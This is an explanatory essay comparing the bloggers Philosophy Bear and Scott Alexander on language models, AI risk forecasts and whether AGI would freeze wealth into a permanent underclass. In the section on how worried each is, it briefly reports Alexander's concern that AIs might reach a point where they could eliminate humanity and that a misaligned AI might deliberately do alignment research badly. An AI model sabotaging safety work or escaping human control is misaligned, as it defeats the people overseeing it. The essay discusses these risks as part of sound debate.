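# Philosophy Bear and Scott Alexander on AI, Wealth and Politics

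## The two writers and the record of their exchanges

Philosophy Bear and Scott Alexander are bloggers who write under pen names about ethics, politics and artificial intelligence. Alexander, an American psychiatrist, runs Astral Codex Ten, which is widely read by people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI. Bear runs a smaller newsletter on Substack and argues from the political left. Alexander has named Bear in at least three posts, always in connection with AI, but this falls well short of a running debate. In one post he took up an argument of Bear's and spent the rest of the post on it. In the other two he pointed readers to an essay.

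### Alexander and his readers

Alexander has written for the community blog LessWrong, at first under the user name Yvain, according to his profile on the EA Forum. Scene Wiki's *Publications*, a machine-made index of Astral Codex Ten, includes that blog's short definition of the rationalist community as people who gather mainly around LessWrong. Rationalists share an interest in reasoning well under uncertainty, and AI risk has long been one of their central subjects. Many also belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. AI risk is one of its main causes.

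Alexander's first large blog of his own was Slate Star Codex. Wikiwand's *Slate Star Codex*, a copy of the Wikipedia entry, dates its launch to February 12, 2013 and its removal to June 23, 2020. Alexander took it down because Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, was preparing an article that would have printed Alexander's full name. The old posts came back online in July 2020 with commenting switched off, and Astral Codex Ten opened on Substack the following January. By then Alexander had made his name public himself, after signing a lucrative deal with Substack and leaving his employer to start a psychiatry business. The Times printed it only afterwards. Quillette's *Scott Alexander Philosopher King of the Weird People* (2021) argued that the newspaper's real story had always been the rationalists rather than the blog. It described them as "a group of weird people" who say weird things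 and so attract clicks.

The blog covers a very wide range of subjects. A dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share data and models, includes Alexander's posts from several months in the spring of 2021. In those months he reviewed a history of neoliberalism, worked out the right dose of an antidepressant, proposed a Bayesian theory of willpower, made a hundred predictions for the year and compared the moral costs of eating chicken and beef. By 2026 much more of the blog was about AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Sitemap* (2026) lists "Every Debate On Pausing AI", "What Happened With Bio Anchors?" and "The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic", along with posts on crime statistics, foreign aid and John Rawls.

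Many people comment on Alexander's posts. The best count comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Your Review* (2025), an anonymous reader's entry in the blog's review contest. The reader scraped the comments on 2,460 posts going back to 2013 and found about 1.8 million, from 24,485 people other than Alexander. Around 40 percent of those people commented only once. The most frequent commenter was Deiseach, with 20,685 comments, followed by John Schilling with 11,607 and Alexander himself with 11,249. Comments per post peaked in April 2016, held at roughly 400 to 600 for the next three years, fell to perhaps 300 to 400 after the move to Substack, and had recovered by 2024.

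### Bear's newsletter

Bear works on a smaller scale and with less polish, apparently on purpose. *thoughts on bear life*, a post on the blog Velcro City, recommends the newsletter based on a single piece made up of 54 half-formed philosophical thoughts. The blogger had heard of it from someone on the social network Mastodon, who said that many newsletter writers would have spread the thoughts over a year.

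The twelve essays listed on Philosophy bear from September 15 to November 20, 2025 give a fair idea of its range. Some are everyday moral philosophy, such as a list of disagreements with the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, or an essay on whether to severely punish a man who has a violent character but has stayed peaceful. Others are political. Bear defends fare-dodging by poor people on public transport, argues that speech is often violence "or morally on par with it", and complains that politics in English-speaking countries is running low on interesting ideas. Another essay tentatively recommends creatine.

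Only two of the twelve pieces are about AI. One, from November 8, asks what becomes of capitalists once capital no longer needs them. The other, a short comment from October 24, is about why AI seems bound to eliminate jobs "one way or another". Its subtitle says that the massive investment in AI is either a bubble or it isn't. Presumably Bear means that a bursting bubble would destroy jobs through a slump, while a sound investment would pay off by doing work that people now do for wages. The second claim is weaker, since an investment can also pay off by making workers more productive. Bear also says at the top of the fare-dodging essay that an AI model wrote one paragraph, which he edited lightly, because he was tired and wanted to publish that day. None of the like, comment or share counts on the twelve pieces exceeds 57.

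Bear explains his outlook most clearly in a question-and-answer thread on Philosophy bear. He says he is a consequentialist, meaning that he judges acts by their results. He also says that most questions about what is good depend on the welfare of sentient beings. He holds an "objective list" view of welfare, on which a good life contains several things that are good in themselves, rather than just pleasure or satisfied desire. These views put him close to many effective altruists in ethics, if not in politics.

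He calls himself "not a joiner", but he broadly supports EA's work on AI, animal welfare and disease, and thinks its direct effects have been "remarkably good". He is much warier of the larger milieu around EA, which he calls the tech nerd sphere. He finds it "quite scary" and gives the investor Peter Thiel as the example. He thinks EA gives people who do not fit existing left-wing frameworks a way into a broad humanitarianism, and he doubts that they would turn out any better without it. So he would rather work out how to reach effective altruists than judge whether the movement is left or right.

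He makes a similar distinction about technology. He writes that speeding up technological growth is wise, except for some biotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. But he thinks people wrongly equate speeding up technology with speeding up capitalism. A reader who shares Alexander's concerns about AI can accept nearly all of this and still be surprised by the conclusions Bear draws from it.

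### How a reader gets Alexander's attention

The obvious way to respond to a post is to leave a comment, but a typical post gets several hundred, so this is also the way most likely to go unread. One commenter in the 2025 review, benwave, says the comment section has grown too big and that "getting your comment noticed is hard".

Alexander compensates by promoting comments himself. When a post draws good replies, he often publishes a follow-up headed "Highlights From The Comments", in which he quotes readers by name and sometimes changes his mind. After he wrote about prescription-only apps for insomnia in 2021, several readers told him about cheaper ones he had missed, and he listed them. He was still writing such posts in January 2026, on baby boomers and on the cartoonist Scott Adams. He also picks out a "comment of the week" in the open threads, which are regular posts for reader discussion.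 In the spring of 2021 he allowed politics only in the even-numbered threads, but in the standing text of later ones he invites readers to post about anything they want.

A blogger who reads Alexander can write an essay and hope that he sees it. If he likes it, he may include it in one of his links posts, which are long numbered lists of things worth reading, with a sentence or a paragraph on each. Inclusion is only a recommendation to look. Alexander opened the links posts of April and May 2021 by warning that he had not independently checked each item and that commenters usually found two or three of them wrong or misleading.

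If an essay is an attack on Alexander, he may answer it in an open thread. Scene Wiki's *Astralcodexten* reproduces one example. Alexander had bet on how soon image generators would master compositionality, the ability to put the right objects in the right relations to one another, and he declared that he had won, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of AI, published a response. Alexander denied that Google had "snookered" him and stood by his claim that the pictures were "some evidence" that ordinary progress was enough, but he conceded that Marcus had made useful points about how sure anyone should be after five examples. When the AI forecaster Katja Grace gave an interview with a segment titled as a rebuttal of him, Alexander replied that he wasn't sure they disagreed, since his post had been a survey of opinions rather than a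 strong defence of one side.

### Where the two have met

Alexander's earliest and fullest engagement with Bear comes in a sceptical post on Astral Codex Ten about chatbots and propaganda. He deals first with the simple fear that language models will mass-produce disinformation. A propagandist could use them to write a separate version for the elderly and for every other group, as advertisers do. Alexander replies that the returns to this diminish quickly and that people already do it by hand. The writer Alex Berenson, the politician Marjorie Taylor Greene and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. each post anti-vaccine material for their own audience. Once ten people are pitching an argument in ten ways, he doubts that another hundred would add much. Even if disinformation is very bad, he can't get too worried about chatbots writing it.

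Alexander then turns to people with "more sophisticated concerns". The one he names is Bear, whom he credits with describing "a broader chatbot propaganda apocalypse", and the rest of the post is about that possibility. Alexander cautions that he is working from the way he thinks about Bear's argument, "which might not be exactly the same as his actual argument". The post is therefore good evidence that Bear gave Alexander a problem he thought worth most of an essay, but poor evidence of what Bear believes. If Alexander's reply succeeds, it answers his own reconstruction of Bear's argument, and not necessarily the argument Bear made.

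He was right to treat the broader worry separately, because his first argument does not apply to it. Diminishing returns set in when many writers compete to broadcast to the same readers. A program that converses with one person for weeks is doing something different, so we can infer little about how well it would work from the existence of ten anti-vaccine columnists.

The second contact is a single item in Astral Codex Ten's *Links For December 2025* (2025), which links to Bear's essay of November 8 and summarizes its argument. Alexander writes that everyone knows AGI could be bad for labour, but Bear argues that it won't be great for capitalists either. Alexander picked up the essay within a couple of months at most.

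In January 2026 Alexander linked to the same essay again. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* opens by listing "Bear" among three articles that inspired the "permanent underclass" meme, the idea that people without wealth will soon lose their last chance to rise. The notes to the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's version of the post (2026), dated January 23, show that the link leads to Bear's essay on capitalists. In the rest of the post, Alexander argues with the meme but doesn't discuss what Bear wrote.

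Bear mentions Alexander in only one passage, where he gives careers advice and doesn't dispute anything Alexander has written. In the question-and-answer thread, a physics student told Bear that Bear and "the rationalist blogosphere more generally" were part of the reason for wanting to work on AI safety. The student had already tried an open thread to find a supervisor and got little from it. Bear suggested posting on the Slate Star Codex forum on Reddit and sending "a personal request to Scott" to share the search. Bear evidently knows how Alexander's readership works and thinks Alexander might help a stranger.

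No comment on Alexander's blogs under Bear's name is confirmed, so there is no firm evidence that Bear is a "frequent commenter" there. A couple of hundred comments would be a reasonable threshold for that description, since the 2025 review's writer had left 225 and ranked 799th, inside the top 4 percent. Even if Bear were missing from the review's figures, that wouldn't settle the matter, because Substack records commenters' names unreliably and a person can post under more than one. Alexander does read Bear's essays and has thought them worth passing on.

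There is also no confirmed exchange between them on politics outside AI, with a claim by Alexander, an objection by Bear and a reply. Bear's October 2025 essay on the exhaustion of English-speaking politics and Alexander's "Political Backflow From Europe", from early 2026, share only a broad subject. Bear sometimes names the writers he argues with. His essay of September 29, 2025 on marginalism, for example, opens with the left-wing policy writer Matt Bruenig and an argument that Bear believes Bruenig has made several times before.

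## Shared ground: language models and AI risk deserve to be taken seriously

Bear and Alexander both think that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have real capabilities. Many critics disagree and call the models "autocomplete on steroids", after the phone feature that suggests the next word. Bear attacked the phrase in an essay, probably from 2024, called "You're not going to stop AI by pretending to be unimpressed by it". Alexander attacked the idea behind the phrase in February 2026, without mentioning Bear.

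### What next-token prediction settles

Developers first train a language model on next-token prediction. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous amount of writing.

Kirgis (2025), in *A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment*, illustrates how this might lead to intelligent behaviour with the last word of an Agatha Christie mystery. Suppose the word is the murderer's name and there are ten suspects. A model that predicts only from which words tend to follow "the murderer was" can do little better than one in ten. A model that also tracks who lied and who inherits can do much better. Training rewards following the plot in this way, because the usual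 penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token, which is about 2.3 for a probability of 10 percent and about 0.1 for 90 percent.

But a model could also do fairly well by learning that Christie likes to make the least suspicious character guilty, or by memorizing the book. The task is next-token prediction in each case, but the model has learned something different. To find out what a model has learned, someone has to test it on an unpublished mystery or examine the model's internals.

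### Bear's four points

In *bear discovers fire*, the Velcro City blogger quotes Bear's case against calling language models autocomplete and answers it point by point. Bear says the label is misleading once a model has gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later stage of training in which people judge the model's answers and developers adjust it to give the kind those people prefer. Kirgis uses chess to explain what reinforcement learning adds, since a player needs to work out what to do next as well as whether he is winning.

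Bear also says the label "autocomplete on steroids" misses the key insight behind language models, which is that predicting the next word can, "with minimal setup", reproduce useful human behaviour such as answering difficult reasoning questions. He adds that the label makes people falsely confident that they know what is going on inside the models. A model of the most likely next word may also contain a model of how the world works, and Bear says that, past a certain point, good prediction requires understanding the world "in at least a functional sense". Finally, he says the label won't comfort people whose jobs consist of receiving and responding with text once these models have replaced them.

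The point about human feedback is true but the least persuasive, since a critic can reply that feedback only refines an autocomplete machine. The point about jobs is harder to dismiss because it doesn't depend on any theory of understanding. A translator can lose her clients to a program whether or not it understands what it is saying.

### Alexander's version

According to *Against LLM Reductionism*, a post on the EA Forum, Alexander had been answering this kind of dismissal since the days of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. His 2026 post builds on *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, an article by the journalist Kelsey Piper in The Argument. Piper calls the claim that AIs merely predict the next word "highbrow misinformation", meaning that it is rarely technically false but always misleading. Like Bear, she points to the later stages of training. Her commenters objected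 that these stages were extra layers on top of a machine that still basically ran on next-token prediction.

In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Alexander leaves the extra layers aside and argues about the prediction itself. He thinks the critics confuse the process that shaped a mind with what the mind does. Evolution shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but people doing sums aren't thinking about either. Evolution also gave the brain ways of learning from experience. According to the theory of predictive coding, the most important of these is to keep predicting the next sensation and correct the errors. A child learns addition partly because only addition reliably predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but afterwards the child just adds. Alexander thinks language models are much the same, and that learning to predict text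 probably gave them a model of the world.

Neuroscientists still argue about predictive coding, but Alexander's main step doesn't depend on it. He needs only the distinction between what a process selects for and how the resulting system works, and the example of evolution is enough to establish that.

His best evidence comes from an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which requires tracking how many characters are already on the line. Claude represents this count on a helix in six dimensions, and compares it with the line length by rotating one curve against another. A single dimension would be too crude, and a separate internal feature for each possible count would take about a hundred dimensions. Counting characters is much simpler than solving a murder, so this doesn't prove that Claude has a rich model of the world. But it does rule out the idea that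 Claude only looks up which word usually follows which.

Bear and Alexander both argue that training a system to predict text can produce a model of the world, so you can't tell what the system has learned from the task alone. Little else in their arguments overlaps. Bear relies partly on human feedback, while Alexander tries to make his case without it. Alexander also draws a comparison with the brain that isn't among Bear's four points, and his post doesn't share Bear's interest in jobs. Alexander is answering people who think that humans do "REAL THOUGHT" and machines don't, while Bear is telling people on the left who want to stop AI that contempt won't stop it.

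### The reply from Velcro City

The Velcro City blogger concedes the point about human feedback but disputes most of the rest. He says a language model can at most be a model of language as people use it, and that language is a poor and contested map of the world. This is a fair warning about errors, but a poor map still contains information about the world, and a program that has to predict millions of medical notes and repair manuals can extract a good deal of it.

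He is more scornful of what he calls Bear's "line go up" argument. Bear had asked what numbers he would have to show people to make them take AI seriously. The blogger replies that the middle of an S-curve always looks like an exponential to someone at that point. He is right that you can't tell from a rising line where it will stop, but an S-curve resembles an exponential in its lower part, not its middle. In a standard S-curve, the proportional growth rate has already halved by the midpoint, so doubling times should lengthen well before the curve flattens.

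The doubling times haven't lengthened. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 METR put this at about an hour for the best model and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later models reached several hours, and METR's figures show faster growth from 2024 on. The tasks are largely software, and progress may still level off, but anyone who took the blogger's advice and expected a plateau would have been badly wrong so far.

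METR's work also helps answer his complaint that AI firms are "not just marking their own homework, they're setting the questions, too". Academic researchers created the benchmark he mocks, a large multiple-choice test of language understanding. His complaint about marking is more justified, since firms often report their own scores, and scores can rise because the questions have leaked into the training data. These problems are a reason to prefer outside evaluators and tasks that resemble real work, but not to ignore the results when an outside evaluator finds the same trend.

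The blogger's most interesting defence of the slogan "autocomplete on steroids" is that it needn't be accurate. He says it is an everyday metaphor that can rouse opposition among people who will never read a philosopher. Perhaps it can, but it works by making the machine sound feeble, and people who believe that have little reason to prepare for a powerful one. They may also stop believing the slogan the first time they use a chatbot successfully. The blogger partly sees this problem. He finds that the more people play with these systems, the more convinced they become, and he attributes this to the technology's power to advertise itself. A commenter named Mark replied that if people who look closely at something keep coming away impressed, it may have impressive abilities.

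The blogger and Bear agree on tactics more than they seem to. Like Bear, the blogger finds it tedious and probably self-defeating to attack AI by pointing out its mistakes, because this accepts the builders' terms of debate. But he fears that praising AI's abilities also helps the builders.

### How worried each of them is

Alexander fears AI a good deal. In *My AI Opinions*, he defines AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs (Alexander, 2026). In June he gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045, assuming no international pause and no catastrophe such as nuclear war. He based these estimates partly on METR's graph of task lengths, which he thinks supports the early end of that range.

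His estimate of disaster is based on a "point of no return", after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the first AIs to reach that point will want to do so. He would say 50 percent if companies did only as much safety work as normal commercial incentives encourage. His estimate is lower largely because he hopes AI itself will solve the alignment problem, which is how to give AI systems the goals people intend, before any AI can take over. He admits that a misaligned AI might deliberately do this research badly.

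He gives the 20 percent as his "p(doom)". If humanity survives, he sees a further 30 percent chance that something else permanently curtails its potential, such as a partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values or a war on the way to superintelligence. Together the two figures imply about a 44 percent chance of a very bad outcome.

He supports activism for a pause "nervously but committedly", though the pause he has in mind is really a slowdown, in which the United States and China monitor each other's data centres and give researchers time to test each generation of AI. He sees about a 40 percent chance of a well-designed agreement before the point of no return. He also sees risks in waiting, and over a 30-year pause he would expect a 5 percent chance of self-destruction from each of bioweapons, nuclear weapons and social decline.

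Bear gives neither dates nor probabilities. In the question-and-answer thread on Philosophy bear, he mentions his doubts about AGI only briefly, in a parenthesis, in an answer that otherwise welcomes faster technology. They could concern extinction, unemployment or the concentration of power. He takes safety work seriously enough to help a physics student who asked him how to get into it. He suggested a thesis on how generalization, the way a model applies what it has learned to new situations, interacts with alignment, and urged the student to contact possible supervisors "like crazy".

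This and his broad support for effective altruists' work on AI put Bear close to Alexander on what needs to be done. But Bear treats the AI safety movement as contested. He says it is nearly always better to ask how "our" side can fight for its share of an ambiguous space than to ask whether the space is good or bad. Alexander's essay, by contrast, is a set of forecasts, and he invites readers to fill in their own numbers.

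### Why the left disputes this

Other left-wing writers had made Bear's complaint too. *My cover story in Jacobin on AI, capitalism, and the x-risk*, a LessWrong post about a 2024 cover story in the socialist magazine, says that "by and large, the left isn't seriously engaging with AI". The dispute intensified after Kagan-Kans (2026) made the case at length in *The left is missing out on AI*, published in the newsletter Transformer. He quotes The Nation, The New Republic, The New York Review of Books and N+1 treating language models as machines that rearrange or predict text without understanding it. The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine".

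Kagan-Kans traces the idea to the linguist Emily Bender, who argues that a system trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn meaning. Because her claim is about what is possible in principle, no test of what models can do could refute it. Bender can reasonably hold this as a philosophical thesis about meaning, but her readers are mistaken when they treat it as a forecast of which tasks a model will fail at.

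Kagan-Kans is less fair when he mocks the left for saying both that AI can't do people's jobs and that bosses will use it to replace them. The two claims are compatible because, as Doctorow and the Velcro City blogger see it, a boss may believe the sales pitch and fire people anyway. But as the systems get better at the work, this view becomes a weaker guide to what will happen.

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, replied with *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He points to polls in which Americans are more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, successful local campaigns against data centres, state laws and the popular Hollywood strikes of 2023. These are good evidence that the left has allies against the AI companies, but much weaker evidence that the autocomplete view is right or even popular. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who campaigns on AI regulation, told Kagan-Kans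 that voters come to him worried about what AI can do. Merchant himself doesn't hold the strong form of the dismissive view. He said in an interview for the Carnegie Endowment that he wouldn't call AI useless and that it can write decent code. Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, found Merchant's rebuttal persuasive but still mostly sided with the critics of the left.

Merchant also objects to the source of the criticism. He describes Transformer as an effective altruist newsletter and suspects that people who accuse the left of ignorance want "to change the very terms of the debate". Bear advises the left to reach out to effective altruists, which would mean working with the people Merchant distrusts.

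Concern about extinction divides the left even more sharply. Kagan-Kans names Senator Bernie Sanders as an exception to the left's neglect. Sanders hosted a panel called "The Existential Threat of AI" with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks. Bender and Hanna (2026) devoted an episode of their podcast, *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, to the panel and called it the latest stop on his "descent into doomerism".

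## Who benefits when AI does the work: the dispute over a permanent underclass

If AI becomes able to do nearly all paid work, people who don't own the machines will depend on the owners or the government for a share of what the machines produce. Two of Alexander's three known references to Bear concern this problem.

### Why today's fortunes might freeze

The version Alexander has discussed most fully comes from "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition", an essay on the blog No Set Gauge and another of the three articles that Astral Codex Ten later credited with inspiring the permanent underclass meme. The argument starts from the assumption that humanity survives the Singularity, when AI progress becomes so fast that it transforms the economy and society. AI then does all the work, including founding companies, so nobody can rise through a good job or business idea. Everyone can consult an equally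 good AI investment adviser and so earns the same rate of return, which keeps the ratios between fortunes where they were when labour stopped paying.

Suppose Ana has $50,000 in shares, Carl has $50 million, and both fortunes grow a thousandfold. Ana now has $50 million, as much as Carl started with, and can buy almost anything that machines make. But Carl has $50 billion, still a thousand times as much as she does, so if they both want the same beach house, he can outbid her as easily as before. Someone who started with nothing gains nothing from this growth.

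Equal returns keep the ratio of Carl's wealth to Ana's constant only if they also spend the same fraction of their wealth. If Ana loses her job two years before the boom, she may have to live on her $50,000, while the same spending would take only a small share of Carl's wealth. So the argument may understate how unequal their wealth would become.

In a note on the cross-posted version of *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, L Rudolf L (2024) complains that many readers take "capital" to mean only money, when he also means things like factories and data centres. His main claim is that when machines replace workers, society has less incentive to care about people, and those who already hold power become more effective and harder to dislodge.

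In Alexander's summary, a rich country has needed an educated and fairly free workforce, which eventually demands democracy and then a share of the wealth, but cheap AI labour removes much of that pressure. Even the best case in the essay is a richer and more unequal Norway, with AI in place of oil, where everyone lives well but there is no social mobility.

### Alexander's first response

In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten, early 2025), Alexander called the essay great but gave eight reasons to doubt it. Some are deliberately wild. AI might kill everyone, or rule so benevolently that property stops mattering. People might move into virtual worlds where anyone can be the richest person. Plutocrats might have thousands of children and split their fortunes among them, though Alexander doubts that enough plutocrats would.

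The reason Alexander finds "pretty likely" is that voters could tax wealth until its return, r, falls below the growth rate of the economy, g. Voters tolerate large fortunes partly because capitalism produces growth, and they may be less generous towards plutocrats who never die and don't work. If r is 3 percent after tax and g is 5 percent, an old fortune's share of the economy halves in about 36 years. Alexander says this would eventually produce universal equality, which is right if the new income goes to everyone equally and the government still answers to voters. No Set Gauge's argument gives reasons to doubt the second condition.

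Alexander also points out that a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, would let people without capital start investing. Suppose the payment is $50,000 a year and investments grow a thousandfold in the first year. Someone who invests half the payment has $25 million by year two, while a friend who spent it all has only the next $50,000. People born a thousand years later would have missed the boom. He therefore thinks the more interesting inequality might be between generations.

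Alexander also made some practical suggestions. OpenAI had capped its investors' profits at 100 times their stake and promised the rest to a nonprofit, but was planning to change the arrangement. His first priority would be to understand the change and, if it was as bad as he suspected, push AI companies back towards the old model. He was less hopeful about campaigning for a wealth tax, because powerful politicians were already trying and losing. He also wondered whether anyone was asking the government to check AI companies' model specs, the documents that set out how a model should behave, for instructions to obey the company over the government. He thought such a clause would be easy to get reversed now, and that reversing it might matter enormously later.

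### Bear on workers and owners

All of this assumes that labour loses its value. Bear made a nearer-term claim in October 2025, that AI will cost jobs whether or not it is a bubble. Employment figures from late 2026 support it only slightly. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) put American unemployment at 4.0 percent, with hiring stalled. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month in a country with roughly 160 million workers. The count leaves out jobs that companies never advertised, and it may include layoffs that would have happened anyway.

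Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. So the AI boom may have created more jobs so far than companies say it has destroyed. But these jobs would disappear first if the boom turned out to be a bubble, so they are poor evidence against Bear.

The LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* accepts only the bubble half of Bear's dilemma. It expects a crisis because people overestimate AI, and calls fears of mass job loss dubious. AI models improved rapidly during 2026, which has weakened the claim that people overestimate them. The warning about a bubble could still be right, since investors can lose money on a technology that works, as many did on railways.

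Bear's November 8 essay, listed on Philosophy bear as "Capitalist strategy when capital doesn't need capitalists anymore", is about owners. Its subtitle says that few people have thought about "the coming redundancy of capitalists". Alexander took the essay's lesson to be that AGI won't be great for capitalists either. The title suggests that Bear also considers how they would respond. Several other writers have reached similar conclusions, but their reasons may differ from Bear's.

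One argument for the conclusion starts from No Set Gauge's own premises. If an AI adviser chooses the investments and AI managers run the companies, the owner contributes nothing except a legal claim. A redundant worker loses their wage straight away, while a redundant owner keeps collecting for as long as somebody enforces the claim. *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass* treats this dependence on enforcement as the owner's weak point. It considers whether someone who gets immensely rich in the next five years, perhaps from shares in an AI lab, would keep their place. The rich are at the top because the state protects their property, and a state that no longer needs them could take it.

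Owners might also miss out on the growth without anyone taking anything from them. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) points out that even today nobody can buy shares in every start-up in Silicon Valley. A pension fund may hold some of them indirectly, but middlemen take a cut at each step and the saver controls nothing. Fast-growing businesses also often need little outside money, and many industrialists started with a small loan to buy one factory or mine. If an AI economy grows like this, new companies could collect most of the gains, and Ana and Carl wouldn't both get their thousandfold return.

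The LessWrong post *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain?* raises the concern that, even without confiscation, some owners could make the law and the financial system so complicated that the other owners lose their wealth through due process. Small shareholders would presumably lose theirs first.

### The moon and the washcloth

By the time Alexander returned to the subject in January 2026, the argument had become a meme whose implied advice was to get rich now. The New Yorker described the meme as partly an online joke and partly a sincere fear that people with capital will buy computing power and use it to do work that others were once paid for.

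Alexander addressed his reply, on Astral Codex Ten, to "neurotic well-off people in Silicon Valley". He describes oligarch capture as a "tiny shoreline" between a "vast ocean" of annihilation and a "vast continent" of post-scarcity, in which production is so cheap that everyone can have plenty. Under oligarch capture, people keep control of AI, but a few of them hold nearly all the wealth and power. Alexander tells his readers they will be fine even then. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10 percent of his wealth, so Alexander says their worst case is owning a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

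The moon is a joke, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. In his earlier post, Alexander put the number of stars in our galaxy at 400 billion. A tenth of those is 40 billion, enough to give five stars to each of the 8 billion people now alive, and Amodei would still have other galaxies left over. This assumes that the population stays fairly small and that Amodei owns galaxies.

Alexander then argues that if these are the last years in which anyone can get rich, as the meme claims, they are also the last in which anyone can change the world, because a person who could change the world could find someone to pay for it. He expects future historians to study this generation in detail, and thinks even small kindnesses may become famous, as St Veronica's did when she gave Jesus a cloth to wipe his face. He concludes that well-off people should do something good or interesting with these years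 instead of worrying about how rich they will be.

People who can no longer get rich won't necessarily lose their influence. Voters can change the world, even though they can't legally sell their votes. If democracy survives, people could keep that influence long after their last chance to get rich has passed.

Alexander decided he had got the tone wrong and set out the argument more plainly in item 5 of Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. He argued that if there is no "crazy AI future", people will still have jobs. Otherwise, the economy might grow 100 times, as in the Industrial Revolution, or a million times if people colonize the solar system. After growth of 100 times, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. Someone with no savings could live as well as today if redistribution moved 1 percent of all wealth after growth of 100 times, or 0.0001 percent after growth of a million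 times. Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

He also conceded that people in the first industries AI disrupts may have "a very bad time" before the growth arrives, and that this could be a very large group, so it is worth having savings. He called coups by AI company executives, rule by a tiny number of very rich people, and gradual disempowerment (a slow loss of human control) "serious concerns". But he thinks that they are more about democracy, freedom and the meaning of life than about whether you personally end up poor, and that starting a software company won't solve them.

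This version is much better than the joke, but two of its steps are doubtful. Present rates of redistribution were set while governments needed workers and answered to voters, and No Set Gauge claims that AI will weaken both conditions. The $2.5 million figure also depends on the stock market growing as fast as the economy, which *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* gives good reasons to question.

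### Has Alexander answered Bear?

Alexander has answered the meme but not Bear's essay. According to the meme, people should acquire capital because it will protect them. Alexander replies that a little capital, or a little charity, will be enough. If Bear is right that AGI is bad for capitalists too, even a lot of capital may not be enough, which undermines both the meme's advice and Alexander's reassurance. It is odd that the essay is listed among the meme's inspirations, although readers could easily have taken the frightening part and ignored the rest.

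Alexander's conclusion could still hold, because people who can't protect themselves by getting rich have even more reason to spend their time on something else. They would also have more reason to be frightened. Bear is not known to have replied to the January post or the clarifications.

### The readers' objections

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten raised much of what Alexander had left out. Many didn't trust the pledge. One asked what happens if Amodei breaks it, or if the winning oligarchs don't include him. Another proposed a test he could pass today: paying one poor woman $100,000 a year for 18 years to raise a child. The total of $1.8 million would be about 0.05 percent of his wealth, which the commenter put at $3.7 billion.

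Others replied that 236 billionaires have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half their wealth, and that "it really only takes one". Even a vain billionaire might enjoy being known for giving everybody a moon. A reader who had spent a career with charities was less hopeful, saying that wealthy donors are mostly sincere but that none gives enough, with few enough conditions, to raise the living standards of a whole population. The donors this reader knew could not have afforded to. A person who owned galaxies could, but everyone else would still depend on that person's goodwill.

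The objection about bargaining power doesn't depend on anyone's character. Workers can now refuse a bad offer. But one reader argued that once nobody wants their labour, politics and law alone will set their income, and nothing will stop a government from halving payments to people with the wrong opinions. *The benevolence of the butcher* makes the same point about strikes: "you can't withdraw labour no one wants". It is equally sceptical of a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to fund a basic income from a tax on capital.

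A tax isn't charity, however, because governments collect it by force. One reader argued that citizens can vote themselves a basic income if the present political order survives, and asked why anyone would respect the property of people who got rich beforehand if it doesn't. Another reader asked why citizens would vote for a basic income later when they don't now. A defender answered that taxing billionaires currently raises too little to be worth much. President Biden's proposed minimum tax on the very rich, for example, would have covered only about 0.8 percent of federal spending. The defender argued that governments would act quickly if a small tax increase could double their revenue.

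The dilemma leaves out the case that should worry people most, in which property rights outlast democracy. Many governments protect their friends' wealth and ignore their voters. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores a future of roughly this kind, where AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, though he treats it as an unlikely but very bad outcome.

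### How wide is the shoreline?

Alexander's post gives no probability for oligarch capture, and his readers disagreed mostly about how likely it is. One said that an upper class which controls the system and shares only when forced is "basically all the human history so far", not a tiny shoreline. A defender replied that no upper class has ever kept everything, and cited feudal lords who helped serfs in a crisis and rich Romans who paid for public buildings. But serfs grew the lords' food, and rich Romans wanted political support, so these examples don't show what an upper class would do for people it didn't need.

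Another reader objected that a future isn't improbable just because it lies between two extremes, since life on Earth already occupies a narrow band between the heat of stars and absolute zero. The reader is right, because extinction and plenty may be the most dramatic outcomes, but that doesn't make them more likely.

One reader gave about a 15 percent chance to another bad future, in which a disappointing AI might cut employment to a third of its former level while raising output by only a fifth. If wages had made up half of the old output, replacing the lost wages would take about 28 percent of the new output. Alexander thinks 1 percent of wealth would be enough after the economy grows 100-fold. His reassurance depends on that enormous growth, so in this future savings would matter a great deal.

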